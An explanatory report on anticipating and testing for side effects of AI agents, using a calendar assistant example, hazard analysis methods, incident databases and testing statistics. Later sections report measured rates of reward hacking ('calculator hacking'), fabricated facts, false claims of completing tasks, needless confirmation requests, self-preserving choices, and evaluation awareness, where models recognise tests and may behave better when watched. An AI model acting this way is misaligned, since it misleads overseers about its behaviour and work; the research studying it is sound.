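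Agents built on language models could in principle ask the user how much damage a task is worth before doing any. But *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that none of the agents it tested after training on examples of what not to do learned to ask even the simpler question of which contact the user meant when a task left that unclear.

### Worlds that the agent sees only in part

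None of the ten methods specifically addresses side effects that the agent can only partly observe. Suppose a robot in a dim hallway hears "don't do that" and can't tell whether it is on the rug or the bare floor. It has to divide the complaint between the two possibilities, and a later complaint or approval may contradict the first. Saisubramanian and colleagues list handling such partly observed side effects as an open problem.

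Schimpf and Fluri argue in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that three leading penalty methods, as originally formulated, require a fully observable world. The methods also need predictions of later events, and small errors accumulate with each predicted step. Schimpf and Fluri ran no experiments. They thought that one of the methods, attainable utility preservation, might work with partial observation if the agent could still learn how valuable each situation was.

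Recent evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that researchers still tend to assume full observation. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity and found problems with partial observability in 40 of them, including 20 clear cases. Eight papers acknowledged the problem but did nothing to mitigate it. The review is not about side effects, so it can't show how common the problem is in side-effects research.

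### Several agents and other people

Leike and colleagues left multi-agent problems out of *AI Safety Gridworlds* because these were harder to build as small grids, not because they seemed unimportant. Researchers have since filled part of this gap. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues argued that an agent should do more than preserve its own ability to do future tasks, and they tested agents that explicitly consider effects on others. In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024) had agents learn together to reduce harm from their interactions while staying close to their best task performance.

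*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* considers warehouse robots that together block a narrow corridor people need to use. A central monitor estimates how much each robot could have reduced the harm, for example by carrying a smaller shelf, and assigns it a proportional share of the penalty. Each robot then replans separately. The method explicitly assumes that the harms do not hinder the task and that the monitor already has a way to score them.

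### Delayed social effects

Runs in the test worlds are too short to show slow effects on people. SafeLife includes effects that spread over time, but its agents have at most about 1,000 steps to finish a level. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes slower risks from AI agents that supply people with information. People might gradually lose control as they rely on agents to process information, and what they know could become more uniform.

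A related benchmark, *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), tests how well AI assistants support their users' ability to make their own decisions. In one test, a simulated user sends a paragraph containing one piece of misinformation, and another language model judges whether the assistant corrects it. An assistant could pass this test every time and still leave its users less inclined to check facts after a year of relying on it.

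## How can designers anticipate side effects before a system runs?

Designers can look for side effects before a system runs by working through a set procedure on paper. Safety engineers have used such procedures on aircraft and cars for decades, and researchers now apply some of them to AI agents. The procedures differ mainly in where the analyst starts, and the starting point largely determines which harms they find.

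A calendar assistant is a useful example for comparing them. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, built on a language model, that resolves scheduling conflicts. It has tools to list events with all their details, modify an event, and send an email. In the scenario, a user's noon appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The assistant offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. Moving the meeting completes the assistant's primary task, but the assistant also mentions the appointment when it emails colleagues about the change.

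### What the assistant can change and who depends on it

A designer can start by listing everything the assistant can change. The example below is for a calendar that several people share.

| What the assistant can change | Who else depends on it | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time of a meeting | Attendees, and people who planned around them, such as a childminder | The entry, yes; a flight that someone has rebooked, perhaps not |
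| Title and description | Everyone who can see the calendar | The text, yes, but nobody can unread it |
| List of attendees | Anyone the assistant adds or removes | Yes, if someone notices before the meeting |
| Room | Other teams and the caterers | Only while the room is still free |
| A repeating series | Everyone in all the future meetings | Only if the calendar keeps old versions |
| Emails | The recipients | No |

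The middle column doesn't include the user, who decides whether the assistant did its job. Most of the harms that don't stop the assistant from completing the task will fall on the people listed in that column.

The inventory also has no row for listing events, because listing changes nothing. But the assistant learned about the medical appointment through the listing tool. A designer who thinks only about changes could easily overlook what the assistant reads.

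### Starting from broken parts

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the parts of a system, then work out how each could fail and what each failure would do. They often score every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first.

Suppose the email tool sometimes fails without an error message. The assistant moves the meeting, Bob never hears about it, and he turns up at noon. An analyst might score this 5 for severity, 3 for frequency and 8 for difficulty of detection, which gives 5 × 3 × 8 = 120. A crash of the whole assistant might be just as severe and frequent, but everyone would notice it, so it would score 5 × 3 × 1 = 15. The scoring therefore gives extra weight to harms that are easy to miss, but only if someone has listed them.

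The leaked appointment would probably not be on the list, because the calendar returned the correct details, the email arrived, and the message clearly explained why the meeting had moved. An analyst could add "the model mentions something private" as a failure, but only if they had already thought of the leak some other way.

### Starting from losses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, deals with this weakness. Doshi and colleagues explain that STPA focuses on interactions because parts that each work properly can still do harm together.

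Analysts first name the losses that people want to avoid. For the calendar, these include private information reaching the wrong person and people missing meetings. They then describe hazards, which are conditions of the system that could lead to a loss. Examples include an outgoing email containing details private to someone other than the recipient, and an attendee believing the meeting is at a different time from the one in the calendar.

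Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The user instructs the assistant, which commands the calendar and the email service. The calendar sends back event details, and the user sees a short message. Bob receives an email, but the diagram has no arrow from him to the assistant, so he can't tell it that 3 p.m. is impossible.

The analysts then go through each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.

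| The assistant... | Moving an event | Sending an email |
|---|---|---|
| doesn't act when it should | The clash remains, and Bob waits alone at noon | Bob never learns about the new time |
| acts when it shouldn't | The meeting lands on the hour when Bob collects his children | The email mentions the medical appointment |
| acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The meeting moves before the user has agreed | The notice arrives after noon |
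| stops too soon or goes on too long | Only half of a repeating series moves | Attendees get a new notice for every time slot it tries |

In the last step, they look for causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about. Different causes may need different repairs. For example, the assistant might mention the appointment because it read the title while listing events, because nothing marked the title as private, or because the user approved the new time without seeing the email.

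With three tools and four ways for each to go wrong, the analyst has only twelve boxes to fill, and the leak fits naturally into one of them. But the analysis depends on which losses the analyst lists at the start. Suppose the assistant learns that junior staff rarely object, so it always moves their meetings. Everyone gets a notice and nobody misses anything, so neither of the two losses above occurs, even though the junior staff have their days rearranged every week.

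Doshi and colleagues adapt the first step to make such omissions less likely. They list everyone the assistant affects, directly or indirectly, write down what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. They then derive two requirements from these losses. Notices must leave out private information unless the user explicitly authorises it, and the assistant must promptly tell all other attendees about any change.

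They then turned the requirements into rules that separate software could enforce regardless of what the AI model decides. They tested the rules in Alloy, a program that searches a simplified logical model of the system for sequences of steps that break a rule. Without the rules in force, Alloy quickly found a sequence in which private data reached an outside email. With them in force, it found none, and the assistant could still reschedule an event and notify the participants. The result covers only sequences up to a limited length and assumes the privacy labels on the data are correct. It also applies only to the logical model, since the software to enforce the rules on real agents was only planned.

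The second rule could itself cause a side effect. An assistant that followed it literally would have to send 200 emails after correcting a typo in an event with 200 attendees, and the proposed design lets it send the first notice to each attendee without asking the user. Designers therefore need to repeat the analysis on their own safeguards.

Language models can do some of this work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA tool that uses them and notes that the tool is itself relevant to safety. The paper therefore applies STPA to the tool, deriving 21 principles for the analyses the tool writes and 8 for the system around it, including the on-call engineer. This is sensible, but models that share a blind spot may well miss the same hazard in both analyses.

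### Sorting situations into known and unknown

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise even when no part of the vehicle is faulty. Examples include a camera that performs poorly in low sun and a driver who misuses a feature in a foreseeable way. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults.

Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Designers could sort the calendar assistant's situations the same way.

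| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Two people in the same office move a meeting | A private appointment clashes with a meeting |
| Unknown | A leap day falls in a repeating series, and nothing goes wrong | The heating in a hall comes on only when an event's title contains the word "hall" |

The engineers shrink the known hazardous group by changing the design or restricting where the system operates. The calendar's designers could, for example, let the assistant edit only events that its user organised. Engineers shrink the unknown hazardous group by looking for situations they haven't thought of, often through long and varied testing. They have to argue before release that the remaining risk is acceptable, and they keep watching for new hazards afterwards.

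The two examples in the bottom row are possible only with hindsight, because an engineer who can write a situation down already knows about it. If the assistant tidied up event titles, the choir would find a cold hall. FMEA and STPA would probably both miss this unless someone knew how the heating worked. ISO 21448 doesn't supply that knowledge either, but it makes teams plan time to search for unknown hazards and justify stopping the search. This is useful because a team with a long list of known hazards may otherwise assume that the list is complete.

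The standard is also about physical injury and damage to health, so a car that splashes pedestrians would mostly fall outside it, as would nearly any mistake a calendar assistant could make.

### Starting from what earlier systems did to their users

Jameson (2009), in *Understanding and Dealing With Usability Side Effects of Intelligent Processing*, compares the drawbacks of intelligent software to the side effects of a medicine, which may have no obvious connection with its benefits. He analyses each side effect by its causes, its consequences for the user, how it changes over time and how designers can prevent it. He also lists the conditions under which a cause leads to a consequence. Each condition suggests a remedy, because designers can try to prevent it.

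Jameson applies this schema to nine kinds of side effect:

- having to switch applications or devices
- having to teach the system
- a narrowing of the user's experience
- poor aesthetics or timing
- having to learn how and when to use the system
- too little control over how it interacts
- threats to privacy
- behaviour that is hard to predict or understand
- mistakes

His analysis of privacy fits the calendar well. The cause is that the system holds sensitive information about its user, the condition is that its visible actions reflect this information, and the consequence is that other people find out. In his example, a user is looking at a document with a colleague when a software agent displays the title of a news story about a new medication. He suggests displaying only a light bulb to indicate that there is something to read. Similarly, the calendar system could send an email that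 gives the new time but no reason.

The schema is also the only one of these procedures that makes the analyst consider how each side effect changes with use. Most of the side effects Jameson describes fade as people get used to a system, but the narrowing of experience tends to get worse. A user who relies on the assistant for a year may forget that Bob can't do afternoons, and would then be less likely to notice a bad suggestion.

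Jameson writes about usability, so he mostly traces consequences for the user. Bob would appear mainly as someone who might read something private. The schema could also miss a slow effect on the whole office. After a leak or two, colleagues might start labelling everything "busy", which would make the shared calendar less useful for everyone. Jameson says his nine kinds are not exhaustive.

### How well people foresee harms

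Most research on anticipation has tested tools that help people think of harms. An early one, AHA! (Buçinca and colleagues, 2023), uses short fictional scenes to describe how a planned AI system could harm different people. Crowdworkers or language models suggest the harms. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) explains that such tools use structured reasoning internally to produce a diverse set of possible harms.

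The most informative experiment is in *Farsight* (Wang et al., 2024). Wang and colleagues asked 42 people who build AI prototypes at Google to work alone for up to ten minutes, listing possible harms of an email summariser. The participants then used one of three aids on a different product, fourteen people per aid. Finally, they listed harms of an article summariser, alone again. The first aid, Farsight, displays news reports of related incidents and uses a language model to suggest uses, affected people and harms. The second, Farsight Lite, is a reduced version, and the third was a written guide that combined existing resources.

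| Aid | Average change in number of harms listed alone |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Written guide | −0.14 |

The ratings of how likely and severe the harms were didn't change significantly, but the raters barely agreed. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Ratings this noisy could easily hide a real change in quality, in either direction. Since the products were exercises, nobody could find out whether any of the harms would occur.

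How the participants searched for harms is more relevant to side effects than how many they found. At first, most started from ways the feature could fail, such as a wrong summary, an approach Wang and colleagues compare to FMEA. After using any of the aids, more of them started from who would use the feature and who would be affected. Farsight most increased the number who considered people who don't use the product, and harms that follow from other harms or occur when everything works as expected. Without an aid, many developers seem to start with the kind of analysis that is worst at finding harms that don't stop the system from completing its task.

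Participants disagreed about whether to count harms to people who don't use a feature. When the tool suggested that students without a maths tutoring app might feel left behind, several considered this crucial, but others argued against counting such harms.

Formal impact assessments, in which a team fills in a questionnaire or scorecard about a planned system, may help in a similar way. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), student teams completed one of three prominent forms for one of two hypothetical video chatbots. The study concluded that the forms could help people imagine and reduce harms.

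Newer tools are designed to give more specific suggestions. The tool in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) instructs a language model to avoid vague entries such as "Creates bias in the system" and to describe how the harm would happen, for example by giving lower scores to résumés with non-English names.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) takes a description of a new product and ranks 2,034 past incidents by relevance, comparing features such as the technology, the setting and the intended users. A language model comparing pairs of recommendations rated those from RiskLens better than a generic baseline's in 86.2% of cases, and in 85.3% of cases for products that appeared in the following twenty months. Participants in a study of 21 people familiar with AI used the incidents to justify their judgments and pointed out missing considerations,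 such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards. Tang and colleagues added 13 features based on these considerations, after which the 86.2% figure rose to 91.4%.

The percentages for later products mostly measure how favorably one model rates another's recommendations, because a language model also supplied the relevance scores that RiskLens learned from. They don't test prediction, since nobody checked whether those products caused the harms in question.

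### Predicted harms and harms that occurred

The best test of a hazard analysis would compare it with the harms the same system later caused. No published study appears to have done this for AI systems, but two make looser comparisons.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected about 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face, for *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of these sections had no substantive content, mostly because the developers had not filled in the template. The study compared the 37,401 mentions of risks in the remaining sections with 967 risks from academic frameworks and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms.

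| Kind of risk | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44% of mentions, compared with 27% of incidents) and about technical failures and limitations (37% compared with 24%). The risk they most overlooked was malicious use, which by definition is not a side effect.

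These percentages are weak evidence of how well developers foresaw the harms of any particular system. One developer might warn about bias in its model, while the incident involves another developer's model. Many developers also copied their risk sections from other cards, and the count includes the copies. Some warnings, such as "makes mistakes", are so vague that almost any incident would match them.

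*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because it matches incidents with the same company's earlier disclosures. Companies on US stock markets must tell investors about risks that matter to the business. The study sorted incidents and company filings into 24 types of risk and found 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after. In 44.8% of them, the company had already disclosed that type of risk. In half, the company did not disclose it either before the incident or in its next filing.

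The rate depended heavily on who was harmed. Companies had disclosed the type of risk in advance for 62% of system failures, but for only 1% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%, although search still worked for its users. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had not disclosed this type of risk. Companies had disclosed the type of risk for 58% of incidents when they supplied the system, but for only 24% when they used another company's system.

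The matching was generous, since one general sentence about inaccurate output could cover hundreds of incidents. But investor filings are a poor record of what designers foresaw, because a company's lawyers may leave out a harm the design team predicted if it would cost the company nothing. The share of harms that nobody foresaw could therefore be much higher or lower than the study's 50%. The study is stronger evidence that companies omit harms to outsiders from their public warnings, whether or not their engineers have thought of them.

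### Past incidents as prompts

Designers can also start from harms that other systems have already caused. Saisubramanian and colleagues set up a public repository of negative side effects, in which each entry describes the setting, the side effect, the place and the date. The first entries came from news articles and scientific reports. Anyone can submit more through an online form, and the team reviews the submissions. The AI Incident Database is broader and much larger. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that one study used the database in an undergraduate machine learning course, where it improved students' understanding of AI harms and increased their sense of urgency about them.

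An incident is most useful when the designer asks how the same mechanism could cause harm in a different setting. Waymo's cars honked at one another all night because each had a sensible feature and many of them shared a car park. Similarly, in an office where everyone has a calendar assistant, two assistants could keep moving the same meeting back and forth, emailing every attendee each time. Jesse Newton's vacuum did most of its damage by continuing to run after it first touched the mess. A calendar assistant that misreads a time zone could likewise repeat the mistake across a whole year of weekly meetings.

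Some designers will not connect a reported problem to their own system. When Farsight displayed a report on bias in software that detects emotion in text, some participants saw at once that their toxicity classifier could have the same problem, and others ignored the report.

Incident collections are biased towards harms that somebody noticed and considered worth reporting. In Allmendinger and colleagues' sample, the companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. The databases rely on media coverage and overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries. Mild harms that leave the task done are the least likely to appear, since the media are more likely to report a chatbot that insults a student than an assistant that wastes ten minutes of a user's day.

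For the same reason, the numbers in these collections are a poor guide to how common a harm is. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and describes such figures as severe underestimates. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that total harm can grow while harm per use falls, if use grows fast enough, so the rise doesn't show that each system is becoming more harmful. Designers can use an incident collection for ideas, but a harm that is missing from it isn't necessarily rare.

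### Can a list ever be complete?

None of these procedures can produce a complete list of possible harms. Dietterich's ramification problem, that nobody can list every consequence of an action, applies to people filling in a worksheet as much as to a planning program. A long list may even be harmful if a team takes it as a reason to stop looking.

Designers can list what the system may change instead of what may go wrong. A calendar assistant could cause too many harms to list, but it can alter only a few things, such as meeting times and titles. A designer could let it change the times of meetings that its user organised, within working hours, and require approval for everything else. The assistant then can't tidy up titles on its own, so the hall's heating, which depends on those titles, keeps working even though the designer doesn't know about it. Later methods apply the same idea by asking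 users which features an agent may alter, or by failing any test run that changes something outside an authorised list.

The reply is right about changes that the designer has not permitted, but it helps less with permitted ones. Moving a meeting to 3 p.m. is allowed, for example, even though it stops Bob from collecting his children. Permission to send an email covers both a brief notice and a message that reveals a medical appointment, although the harm depends on the email's content and who reads it. The designer still has to work out who depends on what each permitted change alters, and STPA and the middle column of the inventory help with this.

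The list is also short only because the assistant has three narrow tools. An agent that can run any command on a computer can change almost anything the computer can reach. Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to task-specific agents because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for general-purpose ones. Asking for approval doesn't fully solve this, since people who get too many requests stop paying attention to them. The method therefore works best for narrow assistants, but many of the agents companies now sell are general-purpose.

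## How much can testing before deployment show?

Designers who cannot list every harm can still run the system many times and watch what it does. How much they learn from runs that show no harm depends first on how many runs they do.

Let *p* be the chance that a particular harm occurs in one run. Assume for now that the runs are independent and that the testers notice every occurrence. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is high, a long series of clean runs is unlikely, so testers who get one can rule out high values of *p*. By the usual convention, they rule out any value that would produce such a series less than 5% of the time. The highest value left satisfies

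(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3 in 10,000. The bound is the highest rate that still fits the result reasonably well, but the true rate may be far lower, or zero. Testers who want 99% confidence replace the 3 with 4.6.

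Suppose that the calendar assistant mentions a private appointment to the wrong person in 1 of every 100,000 requests.

| Requests | Average number of leaks | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 100 | Practically certain |

If an AI assistant leaks private information in about 1 of every 100,000 requests, a team that runs 10,000 test requests will probably see no leak and release it. If customers then make 10 million requests, about 100 of those requests will leak private information.

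Testers also have to notice the leak. If the test oracle detects only a share *s* of the occurrences, testers see the harm at a rate of *p* × *s* and need about 3/(*p* × *s*) runs for a 95% chance of catching it. For the calendar leak, an oracle that detects one leak in ten raises the number of runs needed from 300,000 to 3 million. If *s* is zero, as it is for a harm that doesn't stop the system from completing its task and that nobody checks for, no number of runs is enough.

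For milder and more common harms, *s* is usually the bigger obstacle. A car that splashes somebody on 1 trip in 200 would very probably do so within 600 trips, and any company that tests cars can make 600 trips. But the trips have to be on wet days, and somebody has to record what happens on the pavement.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers who build aircraft controls and similar systems worked out the limits of testing decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, which is an average of one failure per 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average for a failure, and even with 10,000 copies running at once they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli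 add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

Kalra and Paddock did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars' death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human drivers' rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

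Software agents are easier to test in one respect, because a company can run thousands of copies cheaply and faster than people would use them. Butler and Finelli show that if a system receives only one input a month and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. A calendar assistant is closer to this case than an aircraft is. But faster testing helps only with effects that appear as fast as the software runs. If the assistant moves Bob's meeting to the hour when he collects his children, running the software faster won't make him complain any sooner. Butler and Finelli also point out that testers have to check whether each output is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it.

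Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give data from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. They attribute this to testers finding and fixing the common faults early, which leaves rare faults that take longer to find and make less difference when fixed. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

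The same thing can happen with side effects. Suppose an agent can cause 1,000 different harms, each in 1 of 100,000 uses, so that it causes some harm in about 1% of uses. In 10,000 tests, about 95 of the harms would appear. If the team fixed all 95, the agent would still cause harm in about 0.9% of uses.

A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the software for a long time afterwards. This is awkward for companies that update a language model every few months, since retraining can change the model's behaviour on any request. Strictly speaking, runs of the old version without observed harm establish no limit on the harms of the new one. Strigini and Fenton (1996) wrote in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety* that it was still impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before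 the software was in operation.

Few side effects have to be kept below one in a billion. A company might reasonably accept one misdirected email in 100,000, and it can test for that rate if it has a reliable way to tell when an email has been misdirected.

### Estimating rare behaviour from fewer runs

A language model can respond to the same request in different ways, so one harmless response is little evidence that the request will never produce a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure the chance, *q*, that a given request produces the behaviour they are looking for. They can estimate *q* by sampling many responses or by computing the probability of a specific response directly from the model. A few requests with a high *q* often account for most of the risk, and the method predicts the highest *q* in a larger set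 of requests than the one tested.

They transform each chance into a score, −ln(−ln *q*), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of requests. In their data, the points lie roughly on a straight line, which they extend to larger numbers of requests. On such a line, −ln *q* for the riskiest request shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the factor is two thirds. Testers would measure the first two rows and forecast the others.

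| Number of requests | −ln *q* | Chance that the riskiest request produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast how often a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would lead it to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action. Those forecasts were fairly accurate too, but the test used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when doing real work.

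Before using the method, testers need both a check that detects the behaviour in a response and a set of test requests drawn from the same distribution as real ones. A designer can use the method to forecast whether the calendar leak will matter at 10 million requests, but only after thinking of the leak and writing a check for medical details in outgoing emails.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, approach a rare event in stages. One of their targets was a response of at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which wastes a lot of computing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth with the longest responses, all of at least 878 tokens. They then varied those prompts, discarded variations that fell below 878 tokens, and again kept the top tenth, which now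 started at 1,719 tokens. They repeated this with the new top tenth, and the next one started at 8,118 tokens. In the last stage, they varied those prompts and discarded variations that fell below 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the resulting set reached 20,000. Multiplying the shares gives the estimate:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 runs. The same number of ordinary random runs would have produced about one such response on average, too few for a good estimate.

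The stages work only if the harm comes in degrees, as the amount of water on a pedestrian does, so that testers can tell when they are getting closer. They don't work for an email that either reveals an appointment or doesn't. The estimate also depends heavily on the prompts. Eshra and colleagues used a second language model to generate prompts from random numbers, and changing that model changed some estimates by up to a factor of a hundred. They therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

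Testers may also want realistic examples of a rare behaviour, to see what it looks like and what triggers it. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for producing such examples. The researchers collected a billion short responses from a small language model and chose 21 tasks, in which the behaviour occurred in between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 responses. Simple text patterns, such as a swear word or a Chinese character, defined the behaviours. Methods that took little compute, such as instructing the model to show the behaviour, gave examples quite unlike those it produced unprompted. Training the model on genuine examples gave closer matches, but it outperformed the other methods only after about a million runs, because testers first had to find the examples. No method produced faithful examples with little compute, even though the researchers gave every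 method a function that recognised the behaviour.

Methods like these can reduce *n* considerably, but they can't make up for an *s* of zero, because each starts from a check or score that someone wrote for a known behaviour.

### Testing on real conversations

Even a large test can give a misleading picture of real use if its requests are unrepresentative. Littlewood and Strigini observe that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that successful predictions require test cases statistically representative of the inputs in operation. Testers of AI models often select difficult requests instead, to provoke failures. This helps them find weaknesses but gives a poor estimate of how often those weaknesses will matter in use.

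OpenAI has tried a more representative test, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers take recent conversations between users and an earlier model, with identifying information removed, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next response. An automated audit searches these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a language model counts the known kinds. The resulting rates are forecasts of how often each known kind will occur in real use. After the release, the researchers check the forecasts by applying the same counting procedure to real conversations with the new model.

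They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they made forecasts in 20 categories, including sexual content, fabricated facts and false claims of having completed a task. They filed their first forecasts publicly before the release. After the release, they improved the simulation and filed new forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the results, but not strictly in advance.

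One comparison set the simulation against OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concerned extremist content, where the old and new models both scored 0.0% unsafe, so the test predicted no change. In real use, the rate rose roughly twentyfold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses.

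The simulation did less well against the much simpler forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Williams and colleagues had predicted in their public filing that the simulation would be more accurate. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better, so the results did not support their prediction. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This suggests that the method is most useful when a new model behaves quite differently from the old one. But a company can't know before release which rates will change, so it can't use the simulation for those and the old rates for the rest.

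The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Simulation's forecast | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
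| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The last row has the largest error. The forecast predicted that the behaviour would become less common, but it became more common, and the forecast was 21 times too low. Assuming no change would have given a figure about three times too low. OpenAI calls this behaviour calculator hacking and classifies it as reward hacking. It is a dishonest way of doing the task, not strictly a side effect, so the error is evidence about the simulation's accuracy, not about how often models damage their surroundings.

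Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They suspect the main cause was their software for generating responses, which differed from ChatGPT's and which they have since replaced. They estimate that without such differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. More conversations would not have corrected the calculator forecast, because every extra response would have come from the same faulty set-up.

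Most of the 20 categories concern what a model writes to its user, and the simulation stops after a single response. It could detect a model falsely claiming to have sent an email, but it was not designed to detect a real email reaching the wrong person or a later step undoing somebody's work. The sample also left out business accounts, file attachments and OpenAI's coding agent, where many side effects on files and colleagues would occur.

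Independent testers don't have a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the procedure with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outside group could therefore get a rough idea of common misbehaviour in chats, but it would need a different collection for agents that use tools.

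### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model is more careful when it recognises a test, testers will measure a lower rate of side effects than occurs in real use. Additional runs make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

Williams and colleagues looked for three signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test or from a real user. Monitors also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in a test, and for more general thoughts about who was overseeing it and how.

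| Sign | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model states in its reasoning that it is in a test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| The model reasons about its oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

The figures for conventional tests in the middle row come only from tests for scheming and reward hacking. All three rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations. Obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py", seem to have made the conventional tests recognizable as tests.

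These figures are good evidence that conventional tests look artificial, but weaker evidence of how inaccurate the test results are, since a model can recognise a test and still behave as usual. Monitors judged that awareness of being tested affected the model's decisions more often in the conventional tests for misbehaviour than in the simulation, but they had to infer this from the model's written reasoning. Two of the three measures would not detect that a model had recognised a test if it didn't write this down.

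The simulated conversations in this experiment also had an advantage, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had started itself. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations that an older model started. It might detect that the earlier responses are not its own, a possibility the experiment did not test.

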